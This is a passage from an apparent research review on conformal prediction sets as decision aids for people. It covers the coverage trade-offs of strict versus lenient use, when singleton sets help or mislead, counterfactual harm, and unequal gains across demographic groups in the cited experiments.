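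Suppose that coverage is 95% and that people leave 5% of the sets that contain the right label. If they would have picked correctly from 80% of the sets they left, they lose 3.8 right answers per hundred decisions. Suppose they also leave 60% of the sets that miss the right label and are then right 70% of the time. They gain 2.1 right answers, so the strict version would be 1.7 points more accurate. But people may leave sets that contain the right label mostly when they find the photograph confusing. If they would have picked correctly from only 40% of the ones they left, they would lose 1.9 right answers, and the lenient version would be slightly more accurate.

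The advantage of the strict version therefore depends on how well people judge when to choose an option outside the set. Experts who recognize the model's typical errors might do better with the lenient version, but the participants were not experts, and the experiment covered only one task.

### Set size among equally hard photographs

The trade-off matters only if people pick better from shorter sets. This is hard to check in ordinary use, because conformal sets tend to be longer for cases that people also find hard. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez avoided most of this problem by showing every photograph with every set size.

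To study how well people pick from a set of labels, the researchers looked only at sets that contained the right one. If the model ranked the right label fifth, that photograph could appear in the comparison only with sets of five or more labels. Such photographs may be harder than average, which would make long sets look worse than they are. The researchers therefore sorted the photographs into five groups by how often people labeled them correctly, and compared set sizes within each group.

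In the three hardest groups of photographs, both the more accurate and the less accurate half of participants chose correctly more often when the sets were smaller. On easier photographs, people were almost always right, so set size made little difference. The comparison left out sets with only one option, which leave people nothing to choose. In their work on harm, Straitouri and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each true label, such as bottle or oven, and found the same pattern.

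Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez state two versions of the assumption behind this pattern:

- **Interventional monotonicity** is about averages. If a set contains the right label, adding more labels never makes people more likely to pick it.
- **Counterfactual monotonicity** is about individual answers. A person who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. A person who fails to pick it would also have failed with any larger set.

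The experiment supports the first assumption, at least for photographs that aren't too easy. No experiment can test the second directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. The second assumption can fail when people guess, since someone may happen to guess right among three labels but wrong among two.

### Finding the best coverage level

The stronger assumption makes it much cheaper to find the best coverage level. The researchers used 120 calibration photographs, which gives 120 possible thresholds and so 120 coverage levels to compare. Testing each one separately would take many answers. With counterfactual monotonicity, one answer provides information about many levels at once:

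- If the person picks the right label, they would also have been right with every smaller set that contains it, and wrong with every set that omits it.
- If the person gets it wrong although the set contains the right label, they would also have been wrong with every larger set.
- If the set omits the right label, every smaller set omits it too, so the person would have been wrong with all of them.

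The search starts with the middle level. Each answer settles the result for at least half of the remaining levels, so about seven answers are enough to learn something about all 120. The search then repeats with new photographs and drops any level that is clearly less accurate than another. It works only if the right answer becomes known after each decision.

The researchers tested the search by replaying the answers they had collected. It lost fewer right answers while running than standard search methods did. It also found a coverage level that gave higher accuracy than the one found by the earlier method of Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, which predicts people's choices from the mistakes they make when working alone.

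The search still worked fairly well when its assumption was false. In one test, the researchers took each photograph's sets that contained the right label and randomly shuffled which ones people had answered correctly. Even then, one version of the search found a level whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best level's.

### Which labels to leave out

Changing the coverage level changes how many labels a conformal set contains, but labels are still added in the order the model ranks them. This order does not reflect which labels people confuse. In an example adapted from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, the model gives three labels probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. People never confuse the second label with the third, but they often confuse either of them with the first.

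| Labels in the set | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| First and second | 75% | 34% |
| All three | 100% | 44% |
| Second and third | 60% | 60% |

The best set leaves out the label the model ranks as most likely, so a conformal method that follows the model's ranking could never produce it. The set contains the right label only 60% of the time, but people always pick correctly when it does.

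Finding the best set for every case is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in general. The paper therefore proposes a shortcut that builds a set by repeatedly adding the label that most improves the expected accuracy. In simulations, this raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.5% on the photographs described above and from 86.0% to 87.4% on even noisier ones. These gains are small compared with those from using sets at all, since without help the simulated people were right only 60.3% of the time on the noisiest photographs.

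The shortcut requires knowing which labels people confuse, and these may differ from person to person. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends compulsory choice to several experts, each of whom must select from a set.

### Narrowing the available actions

A model can also limit the moves available in a longer task. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people each play ten games in which a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chooses one burning tile to extinguish, while the other fires may spread to neighboring tiles. Players try to save as many tiles as possible.

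An AI trained on 150,000 simulated games scored every possible move. Players could choose only moves that scored close enough to the best one, and the researchers varied how close a move had to be. The limits ranged from one that usually allowed only the AI's preferred move to one that allowed any burning tile.

At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The score is roughly the number of tiles lost, counted as a negative, so players lost about 30% fewer tiles than people without help. On these figures, the AI alone would have lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided people. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided people came from the AI's skill, and the players' choices added a little more.

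With that small addition, the players and the AI achieved complementarity, and their advantage over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The advantage may be overestimated, because the researchers used the same games to pick the best setting and to measure its advantage. The players and the AI also saw the same board, so the advantage can't come from information that only the players had. People who do have information the AI lacks, such as a doctor who has talked to a patient, might add more.

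Omitting the best option does less harm in the game than in photograph labeling, because most moves are better or worse rather than right or wrong. A player who can't make the best move may still save most of the forest, but a person labeling a photograph must give a wrong answer if the set omits the right label.

### The cost of having no choice

People may dislike a system that makes them more accurate. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) studied this with 274 people supervising simulated delivery drones. Each person watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or an obstacle ahead. After each video, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately.

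The screen always showed six actions. Depending on the group, people could select one, two, four or all six, and any others were grayed out. In each of the first nine rounds, exactly one action saved the drone, and everyone could select it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so the researchers left it out when they calculated accuracy.

People with one selectable action made faster and more accurate decisions than the other groups. They also reported a lower workload than people with four or six. The gain in accuracy came from the experiment's design, because the only available action was always right. With a less reliable AI, people with one option would make every mistake the AI made.

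The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ clearly in overall accuracy or speed. When Faas and colleagues made the smaller sets, they kept the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study. Removing options that few people would choose anyway can't improve accuracy much, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that people pick better from smaller sets. The experiment also had only nine scored decisions per person, so it could have missed modest differences.

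People rated from 1 to 7 how free they felt to make their own decisions and how meaningful they found the task. The table shows how much lower the ratings were in the group offered only one action than in the three groups that had a choice.

| Rating | Gap after the first round | Gap after the ninth round |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.2 to 0.5 points | 0.6 to 0.9 points |
| Meaningfulness | 0.0 to 0.3 points | 0.5 to 0.7 points |

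The gaps grew within a single session, but the experiment can't show whether they would keep growing over months of work. The groups did not differ measurably in motivation, though Faas and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for a difference to appear.

People felt more autonomous with just two actions to choose from than with one. Designers might therefore be able to remove many poor options without much effect on how people feel about their work. Faas and colleagues warn that this could also tempt designers to offer choices that make no practical difference.

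Among people who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with accuracy about five percentage points higher. This doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions, because people learned after every round whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more in control.

When a conformal set contains only one option, people using a strict system have to choose it. The drone experiment doesn't show how they would feel about this if one-option sets were mixed with larger ones, because each person could choose from the same number of actions throughout.

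### Errors that people can't avoid

The main objection to a strict system is that it can force people to be wrong. A doctor who recognizes a disease can't give the right diagnosis if the options offered omit it. Straitouri and colleagues use the term counterfactual harm for cases where a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. A system can cause such harm and still raise average accuracy if it corrects more mistakes than it creates.

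They reply that designers can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, and can limit it. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, harm occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set omits the right answer. Designers can therefore take cases that people have already answered without help, work out which sets the system would have shown, and count how often those sets would have left out a correct answer that the person gave.

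Suppose people answered 100 past cases and got 77 right. The system's sets would have left out the right answer in five of the 100 cases, including three that people had answered correctly. The estimated harm is then 3%.

To keep harm below a chosen limit, the researchers use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that can limit other kinds of error besides missing the right answer. The method adds one hypothetical harmful case to the past cases, then makes the sets just large enough that the share of harmful cases is no more than the limit. The extra case is a precaution, because the next person to use the system could also be harmed. With 199 past cases, a 5% limit allows harm in at most nine of them, and a 1% limit allows harm in only one.

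This guarantee depends on an assumption that no experiment can test. If we assume only that smaller sets help on average, some people who would have been right alone might pick wrongly from a smaller set, as long as enough others improve. The harm could then also include every case in which people were wrong alone and the set contained the right answer. The example has 21 such cases, so the harm could be between 3% and 24%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that this range is often wide in their data.

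They tested the method on noisy photographs with five different image classifiers. Every strict system caused some harm unless it offered all 16 labels, which meant people were working alone. The method usually kept harm below the limit but was often more cautious than necessary, especially when it had few past cases to learn from.

Limiting harm sometimes reduced accuracy. At the noise level of the main experiment, the most accurate systems caused more than 1% harm, so a designer who limited harm to 1% had to accept lower accuracy. On clearer photographs, limiting harm hardly reduced accuracy.

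Voluntary advice also causes harm when it persuades someone to abandon a right answer, but the amount depends on how people respond, and a careful person can avoid it. The designer of a strict system can limit the average harm, but a person given a bad set of options can't escape them. The limit also treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a cancer is usually worse than missing a rash. And because the limit applies only to the average, harm could be much more common for some groups of patients than for others.

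The limit also depends on future cases resembling past ones. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people were 52% accurate on one group of distorted photographs without any predictions. A strict system using the top-10 lists would have capped their accuracy at 20%. A strict system therefore needs a way to detect unfamiliar cases and let people answer them freely.

Another response to the objection is to build the set from both the person's judgment and the model's predictions. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes joint sets that balance complementarity against counterfactual harm. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) uses the person's feedback to build the set. Its goal is for the AI to add correct answers the person missed without removing those the person already had.

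## Why do sets with one option help most?

A singleton contains only one label, so a person who accepts it is right whenever the model is. With a longer set, people also have to pick the right label, and in the emotion task they often failed to. Cresswell and colleagues found that people were most accurate on questions where the conformal set was a singleton, and that conformal sets had their biggest advantage over other kinds of help on those same questions. But some singletons are wrong. Singletons also tend to appear on easy questions, so having only one label doesn't explain all of their success.

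### Longer sets from the same model

After the main trial, Cresswell and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with 150 new participants. They did not register these experiments in advance and do not claim that the results are statistically significant.

One follow-up repeated the emotion task with longer conformal sets from the same model. The researchers kept the target coverage at 91.5% and lengthened the sets mainly by raising a setting called the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, which makes the model's probabilities for the labels more even without changing their order. For example, if the model's raw scores for three labels are 2, 1 and 0, the labels get probabilities of about 96%, 3% and 0.1% at the lower temperature and 60%, 28% and 13% at the higher one.

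| Sets shown | Average size | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, main trial | 2.49 | 59.1% |
| Conformal, follow-up | 2.77 | 56.9% |
| Top-3, main trial | 3 | 55.4% |

For each set size, people were about equally accurate in both experiments, but the follow-up had fewer sets with one option. Cresswell and colleagues conclude that this shift to longer sets lowered overall accuracy.

The 2.2-point fall is weak evidence by itself. The published standard errors imply that a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The researchers also recruited the follow-up group later, so participants were not randomly assigned to the shorter or longer sets.

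Cresswell and colleagues found steady accuracy at each set size but lower accuracy overall, which is what we would expect if longer sets make the choice harder. If accuracy depended only on how hard the comment was, adding labels to the sets for harder comments could raise accuracy at each size without changing overall accuracy. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on 20 singletons, 70% on 10 others, and 60% on 30 pairs. Now the model adds a second label to the 10 harder singletons. Accuracy on singletons rises from 83% to 90%, because only the easiest are left, and accuracy on pairs rises from 60% to 62.5%, because the added ones are easier than the other pairs. Overall accuracy doesn't change. With only 50 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a rise of a few points at some sizes.

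The researchers show how often each set size occurred in bar charts without printing the percentages, but the range of possible percentages can be calculated from the average set sizes. The emotion sets had one to four labels, so at most about 50% of them could have had only one label where the average was 2.49, and at most 41% where it was 2.77. In the main photograph task, the sets had up to five labels and averaged 1.68, so between 32% and 83% of them had only one label, assuming none were empty.

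### A better model

The other follow-up repeated the photograph task with a weaker model, whose top prediction was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model in the main trial. One new group saw the weaker model's conformal sets and another its top-3 sets. Because its top-3 sets left out the right label more often, the target coverage for the conformal sets was 80.5%, down from 93.5%.

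With the better model, coverage and adoption rose by similar amounts for conformal sets and top-3 sets, but accuracy improved much more for people with conformal sets. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this difference to conformal sets with only one label, which the better model produced more often. Top-3 sets always had three labels.

The differences were small in absolute terms. The four group averages that Cresswell and colleagues plot are all between roughly 85% and 89%.

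These averages also show that people rejected most of the weaker model's wrong sets. In every 100 decisions, about 20 of its sets missed the right label, and people chose a label outside the set about 20 times. If they had rejected only ten of the wrong sets, they would have made ten errors by choosing from the other ten and ten more by rejecting sets that contained the right label. Their accuracy could then have been at most 80%. They reached 85%, so they must have rejected at least 12 or 13 of the wrong sets.

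People could produce these numbers by judging the model well or by ignoring the sets entirely. Unaided people were right more than 83.3% of the time in this task, so they often knew the right answer when the set didn't contain it. This may be why higher coverage helped the group with top-3 sets so little. People would probably have chosen many of the labels that the better model added to its sets anyway.

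Higher coverage can't explain why conformal sets gained more, because coverage rose by a similar amount for top-3 sets. The follow-up shows that people benefited from better conformal sets, and more singletons are one likely reason. But a better model can also shorten its longer sets, replace confusing wrong labels with less confusing ones, and be right more often when it offers a singleton.

### How well people picked from the sets

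The published figures for the emotion task limit how often people could have chosen the right label when the set contained it. In the main trial, about 92 of every 100 conformal sets contained the right label. About 92 of every 100 answers came from the set, and about 59 of every 100 answers were right.

If people chose a label outside the set only in the eight cases where the set lacked the right one, and always chose correctly in those cases, then 51 of their 59 right answers came from the 92 sets that contained the right label, a success rate of 56%. At the other extreme, if they never went outside a set that lacked the right label, then they went outside eight sets that contained it. All 59 right answers then came from the remaining 84 sets, a success rate of 70%.

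The true rate is probably near 70%. If people left right and wrong sets equally often, it would be between 69% and 70%. For it to be as low as 56%, people would have to leave the set only when it was wrong and then always answer correctly, but they are right only about 48% of the time without help.

This success rate includes sets with one option, where it is 100% by definition. If the overall rate were 70%, the rate for longer sets would be 62.5% if one-option sets made up 20% of the cases in which people chose from a set that contained the right label, and 50% if they made up 40%.

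### Two imaginary decision-makers

Whether singletons help depends on how well people recognize the right answer when they see it. The expert verifier and the random guesser in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* are the two extremes. The verifier always picks the right label if the set contains it, so singletons don't improve its accuracy. The guesser picks a label from the set at random, so its accuracy is coverage multiplied by the average of one divided by the set size, among the sets that contain the right label.

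Sets with one label raise the guesser's accuracy even when the average set size stays the same. Suppose coverage is 90%. If every set has two labels, the guesser is right 45% of the time. If half the sets have one label and half have three, the average is still two, but the guesser is right 60% of the time.

The next table compares these imaginary people with the real ones in the emotion task. The guesser's ranges cover every mix of set sizes from one to four that gives the published average, assuming coverage is the same at every size. For the longer conformal sets, coverage is the 91.5% target.

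| Sets shown | Random guesser | Real people | Expert verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, average size 2.49 | 38% to 58% | 59.1% | 91.8% |
| Conformal, average size 2.77 | 34% to 51% | 56.9% | 91.5% |
| Top-3 | 31.5% | 55.4% | 94.4% |

Real people did worst with top-3 sets, even though these had the highest coverage and the verifier would do best with them. People were also far less accurate than the verifier with every kind of set. Evidently, many of them could not tell which emotion was right even when it was on a short list, and a set with one option helps most in that situation.

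*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* also considers a mixture, a person who acts as the verifier in some cases and as the guesser in the rest. Someone who acted as the verifier 38% of the time would match people's accuracy with top-3 sets. With the shorter conformal sets, the same person would be right between 59% and 71% of the time, depending on how many sets were singletons. Real people's accuracy was at the very bottom of that range, perhaps because there were few singletons. Or singletons may have appeared mostly on comments where people could already pick the right label out of three, so that they had less to gain than the mixture suggests.

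The verifier and the guesser, the two extremes, can need very different sets. In a test with photographs of 1,081 plant species, sets designed to include the right label at least 90% of the time for every species had 780 labels on average. Such sets would suit a verifier willing to search a list of any length, but would be nearly useless to a guesser. Ordinary conformal sets with 90% coverage averaged only 1.57 labels, but for 421 of the species they contained the right label less than half the time. According to the paper, accuracy doesn't measure the effort of searching a long list, so even a verifier may prefer a set with one label.

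### Why a longer set leaves the choice open

A set with several labels does not show which is most likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that this leaves no single best way to use such a set, even for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. The best use depends on what the person already knows, which the set does not include.

The problem shows up in an example based on numbers from their paper, with invented diagnoses. Before seeing any suggestion, a doctor thinks a skin condition is eczema with probability 1/2, psoriasis with probability 1/3 and melanoma with probability 1/6. The model then gives a set with a stated coverage of 95%.

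| How the doctor uses the set | The set is psoriasis and melanoma | The set is psoriasis alone |
|---|---|---|
| Divides 95% among its labels in proportion to earlier beliefs | Psoriasis 63%, melanoma 32% | Psoriasis 95% |
| Treats its labels as equally likely and rules out the rest | 50% each | Psoriasis 100% |
| Guards against the worst outcome | Acts as if it is melanoma | Acts as if it is psoriasis |

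The doctor's approach hardly matters when the set contains only psoriasis, because all three approaches lead to that diagnosis, whereas they lead to three different decisions when the set has two labels.

None of these approaches is fully rational. The approach in the top row treats the average coverage as the chance that this particular set is right. A doctor with perfect knowledge of how skin images relate to diagnoses would not need the set. Someone without that knowledge could work out the best answer from a record of how often each label was right after each possible set. But 20 labels can form more than a million sets, and most of them would rarely appear. Only 20 of those sets contain a single label, so a person could realistically learn from experience how far to trust each one.

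Hullman and colleagues also consider the case where checking each option takes effort. A person may then sensibly check only some of the options, and a set shows which ones to start with. Singletons would therefore help people answer faster as well as more accurately. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people in every group took longer on questions where the model was less certain, and conformal sets sped people up most when the sets had only one option.

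### Are singletons just easy questions?

Conformal prediction produces a set with one label when the model strongly favors that label, which usually happens on easy questions. In an image-labeling experiment from Jessica Hullman's lab, described in her *conformal prediction and people* (2024), sets were larger when the image was harder for the model. Sets for ordinary images averaged about 11 labels when the image was easy and 30 when it was hard. For distorted images, the averages were about 17 and 61.

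Many of the questions that get singletons are also easy for people. In all three of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, the control group did better on these questions than on the others. High accuracy with singletons is therefore not evidence that singletons help.

Comparing the three groups on the same questions avoids this problem, because the questions were equally easy for each group. The model had fixed the size of each conformal set before anyone answered, so Cresswell and colleagues could select the questions with singletons and compare people who saw the singleton, a top-3 set or no set. People who saw the singleton were the most accurate, and their advantage over the other groups was larger than on questions with longer conformal sets.

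People did better with singletons than with top-3 sets from the same model. Each top-3 set included the singleton's label and two others, so top-3 sets must have contained the right answer at least as often. Removing the two extra labels therefore helped people, even though it could not raise coverage.

This analysis was also exploratory, and it can't distinguish between two explanations. People may have done better because they had nothing to choose between, or because the model offered several labels on other questions and they took a single label as a sign of confidence. The trial had no group that saw exactly one label for every question. Such a group would have had the same simplicity without the sign of confidence. With noisy photographs, people chose better from shorter sets when difficulty was equal, but that comparison left out sets with only one label.

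### How often singletons are wrong

Coverage is an average over sets of all sizes, so sets with one option can be right less often than the stated coverage. A reader commenting on Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* warned that people may wrongly assume these sets are at least that accurate. The screens in Cresswell and colleagues' trial could encourage that assumption, because they showed the same percentage for sets of every size.

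Wang and colleagues tested a method for which the assumption is always false. It produces as many singletons (sets with one label) as it can and offers every possible label otherwise. A set with every label always contains the right one, so all the misses are singletons. We can therefore calculate how often the singletons were right from the published coverage and singleton frequency.

| Task and model | Coverage | Singleton frequency | Singletons that were right |
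|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, stronger model | 95.0% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Everyday images, weaker model | 94.9% | 75.1% | 93.2% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 95.0% | 45.6% | 89.0% |
| Microscope images of kidney cells | 95.0% | 43.8% | 88.6% |

On kidney cells, more than one in nine sets with one option were wrong, compared with one in twenty sets overall. The gap between these error rates is largest where one-option sets are least common, because the same number of errors is divided among fewer of them.

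For other methods, the same reasoning gives a worst case. If 92% of sets contain the right label and 20% of sets are singletons, all eight misses in every 100 sets could be singletons. Only 12 of the 20 singletons, or 60%, would then be right. But all 20 could also be right, so we can't work out the accuracy of singletons from coverage alone.

In practice, longer sets can be less reliable. Wang and colleagues grouped sets by size and measured the largest gap between actual and target coverage in any group. For one standard method, with the weaker model on everyday images, the gap was about 20 points. The target was 95% and coverage can't exceed 100%, so coverage in that group must have fallen to about 75%. That group can't be the singletons, because they made up 53% of the sets, and if a quarter of them had been wrong, the overall miss rate would have been far above 5%. At least 90% of these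 singletons were right.

Singletons can also be common without such large gaps. When Wang and colleagues tuned their own method to reduce the largest gap, that gap fell to about 4 points, and 70% of the sets were singletons. However, the sets averaged 3.4 labels, compared with 2.3 for the standard method.

### What a wrong singleton does

If people accept a singleton whether it is right or wrong, it improves their accuracy only if it is right more often than they would be alone, as with any single suggestion. Singletons tend to appear on easy questions, where people do well without help, so the singletons have to be very accurate. Suppose people alone are right on 70% of these questions and accept 90% of the singletons that contradict their own answer. If only 60% of the singletons are right, as in the worst case above, accuracy falls by nine points.

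A wrong singleton could be more harmful than a wrong longer set, because it looks certain and offers no alternatives to make a person hesitate. In the skin example, a doctor who guards against the worst outcome follows up on melanoma if it is one of two labels, but a set containing only psoriasis doesn't prompt that follow-up. Hullman suggests that a longer set may lead a hurried doctor to consider a condition they would have overlooked. In her later post, she adds that even a set with a misleading guarantee can be useful if it gets people to think more broadly. A singleton can do this only by offering a label the person hadn't thought of.

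Still, the limited evidence does not show that one wrong label misleads people more than several do. In the image-labeling experiment, the single label and the list of ten both usually missed the right answer on hard, distorted photographs with larger sets, and the list lowered people's accuracy more. The list may have given people more tempting wrong answers to choose from.

That comparison isn't a direct test of conformal singletons. People in the single-label group saw one label for every image, along with the model's score for it, so getting just one label didn't mean the model was confident. A conformal singleton appears only when the model strongly favors one answer, so people may find it harder to reject. Cresswell and colleagues published adoption rates only for all set sizes combined, so their results don't show how often people rejected wrong singletons. Participants also got feedback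 after each question and could have learned from it how reliable singletons were.

In reply to the reader's warning, Hullman suggested that designers could withhold singletons or very small sets. That would prevent people from trusting these sets too much, but on Cresswell and colleagues' evidence it would also remove the sets that help most. A less drastic option is to check how often singletons were right on past cases with known answers, and show people that figure instead of the overall coverage.

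### Separating singletons from set size

In all of these human experiments, the condition with more singletons also had smaller sets on average, or probably did. Wang and colleagues' method could be used to separate the two effects. On the kidney-cell images, 36% of its sets were singletons, compared with 21% for the standard method, yet its sets were larger on average (2.85 labels versus 2.65). Both methods had 95% coverage. The researchers did not test the sets on people.

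People should do slightly worse with the new sets if they benefit mainly from a shorter average list, but better if they benefit mainly from singletons. In a rough calculation that treats all the longer sets as average-sized and assumes equal coverage at every size, the random guesser's accuracy rises from 44% to 50%, while the expert verifier's stays at 95%. The experiment would also need to record accuracy on right and wrong singletons separately, because up to 14% of the new method's singletons could be wrong without lowering its overall coverage below 95%.

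## Does adoption or singleton frequency explain which groups benefit?

Prediction sets often improve people's accuracy more for some groups than for others. In trials that compared several possible reasons, these unequal gains correlated with differences in set size and singleton frequency, but not clearly with differences in adoption or coverage. This favors singleton frequency over adoption as an explanation, but the evidence is a correlation across nine comparisons, and adoption hardly varied between groups.

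### Three tasks and three kinds of set

In their earlier trial, sets had raised people's accuracy on some objects and lowered it on others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether the same happens when the cases are people. They recruited 600 participants online, who gave 30,000 answers in three tasks:

- **Photographs** (from a dataset called FACET). Participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose one of 20 occupations, such as farmer, guitarist or hairdresser. The groups were four age labels: younger (under 25), middle, older (over 65) and unknown.
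- **Biographies** (BiosBias). Participants read a short biography and chose one of ten occupations. The groups were women and men.
- **Voices** (RAVDESS). Participants heard an actor speak a short phrase and chose one of eight emotions. The groups were female and male actors.

The groups consist of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants who judged them.

In each task, 50 participants worked without help, and 50 saw each of three kinds of set. All three kinds came from the same model and aimed for 90% coverage:

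- **Pooled sets** use one threshold for everyone, like the conformal sets described so far.
- **Equal-coverage sets** use a separate threshold for each group, so that every group gets about 90% coverage.
- **Average-k sets** contain every label whose probability is above a cutoff, which the researchers choose to give a certain average number of labels. These sets have no coverage guarantee, but the researchers adjusted the average until coverage was close to 90%.

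Participants could choose any label and saw the right answer after each response.

Disparate impact is the largest difference between any two groups in how much the sets raise accuracy. If sets raise accuracy from 70% to 80% for one group and from 50% to 54% for another, the disparate impact is six points. If both groups gained equally, the disparate impact would be zero, but the original 20-point gap would remain.

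### Why equal coverage makes set sizes unequal

Many researchers have treated equal coverage as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. With one threshold for everyone, coverage tends to be higher for groups that are easier to classify. Equalizing coverage requires a looser threshold for the harder groups, which adds labels to their sets, and a stricter one for the easier groups, which shrinks theirs.

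In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both kinds of set for the photograph task and published figures for each age label. The rebuilt sets differ slightly from the ones participants saw.

| Age label | Pooled: coverage | Pooled: average size | Pooled: singletons | Equal-coverage: coverage | Equal-coverage: average size | Equal-coverage: singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
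| Younger | 95.3% | 2.17 | 50% | 92.0% | 1.62 | 67% |
| Middle | 88.6% | 2.72 | 29% | 89.2% | 2.93 | 24% |
| Unknown | 89.5% | 2.72 | 29% | 89.8% | 2.60 | 30% |
| Older | 84.6% | 2.91 | 19% | 89.0% | 4.31 | 0% |

Coverage for older people rose by about four percentage points, but none of their sets were singletons anymore. Sets for younger people, whose occupations the model already recognized best, became shorter and more often singletons.

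*On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) proves that this trade-off is hard to escape. Under one shared threshold, coverage above the target in some groups balances coverage below it in others, weighted by group size. If the groups that need looser thresholds already have larger sets at a shared threshold, no choice of thresholds can give every group both the target coverage and the same average set size. Equalizing the set sizes makes coverage unequal again. The proof is only about the sets, so it doesn't show whether unequal coverage or unequal set size does more harm to people's decisions.

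### Which groups gained

Cresswell and colleagues measured gains with odds ratios. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong one, and the odds ratio is the odds with sets divided by the odds without them. For someone who is right 60% of the time without sets, an odds ratio of 1.43 means an accuracy of 68%, and 1.12 means 63%. The estimates come from a regression that accounts for the difficulty of each case and for each participant giving 50 answers.

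The "largest ratio" in the table is the odds ratio of the group that gained most divided by that of the group that gained least. It is 1 if every group gained equally.

| Task | Group | Average-k | Pooled | Equal-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Middle | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs | Unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
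| Photographs | **Largest ratio** | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Biographies | **Largest ratio** | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Female | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices | Male | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| Voices | **Largest ratio** | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal-coverage sets had a larger ratio than pooled sets in all three tasks, as Cresswell and colleagues predicted when they registered the study. In the voice task, pooled sets helped equally with female and male actors, but equalizing coverage created a gap between them. In the biography task, pooled sets helped more with men's biographies, while equal-coverage sets helped more with women's.

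In the photograph task, equal-coverage sets may have made participants less accurate about older people and those of unknown age (odds ratio 0.91 for each), but neither result is statistically significant. Only about 6.5% of the photographs showed older people, so the estimate for them rests on roughly 160 answers for each kind of set.

The largest ratio also tends to exaggerate unfairness, because it can never be below 1 and chance differences between groups push it up. Cresswell and colleagues use it as a descriptive figure and rely on the agreement among the three tasks. But with only three tasks, if the two kinds of set were equally fair and chance alone determined which had the larger ratio, all three results would still match the prediction one time in eight.

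Randomization strengthens this comparison. Participants in each group saw questions from the same collection and sets from the same model, and only the rule for building the sets differed. But changing the rule changes coverage, set size and singleton frequency together, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

### Adoption against singleton frequency

To look for the cause, Cresswell and colleagues compared the groups with the largest and smallest gains in accuracy for each of the nine combinations of task and kind of set. They compared the groups' coverage, adoption, average set size and singleton frequency.

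Disparate impact was larger where set sizes and singleton frequencies differed more between groups. It had no apparent relationship with differences in coverage and no strong relationship with differences in adoption. The fairest of the nine combinations, pooled sets for voices, had the largest difference in adoption.

The next table shows the four combinations that have exact adoption rates by gender in Liu and colleagues' reanalysis of the human data.

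| Task and kind of set | Coverage gap in points | Gap in average size | Adoption: female / male | Odds ratio: female / male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, pooled | 2.7 | 0.03 | 92.3% / 93.9% | 1.46 / 1.63 |
| Biographies, equal-coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 92.3% / 94.5% | 1.91 / 1.44 |
| Voices, pooled | 3.9 | 0.07 | 90.7% / 88.0% | 1.34 / 1.36 |
| Voices, equal-coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 92.0% / 92.2% | 1.43 / 1.12 |

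For male voices, adoption was four points higher with equal-coverage sets than with pooled sets, but the gain in accuracy was smaller. One likely reason is that the equal-coverage sets were longer, which can raise adoption without changing anyone's answer. In Liu and colleagues' rebuilt sets, male voices had the lower coverage under a single threshold, so equalizing coverage would add labels to their sets.

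Singleton frequency can differ between groups much more than adoption does. In the rebuilt sets for biographies, 62% of pooled sets for women and 60% of those for men were singletons. With equal-coverage sets, the figures were 65% for women and 29% for men, a gap of 36 points. Human adoption differed by about two points.

Adoption varied too little to explain much of the difference in benefit between groups. The published human adoption rates are all between 88% and 97%. Moving one more answer into the set can add at most one right answer, so closing the largest adoption gap in the table, 2.7 points, could change accuracy by at most that much. With equal-coverage sets for voices, adoption differed by only 0.3 points, but the odds ratios imply that accuracy gains differed by five or six points for someone who is right 60% of the time alone.

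The trials therefore give good reason to think that differences in the adoption rate didn't cause these gaps. They can't show that adoption is unimportant in general, and it might well have mattered if people had ignored half the sets for one group and followed nearly all of them for another. An overall adoption rate can also hide differences between groups in how selectively people followed the sets.

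The case for set size and singleton frequency also has weak points. The nine combinations aren't independent, because the three kinds of set in each task share one control group of 50 people. An unusual control group would distort all three comparisons in that task.

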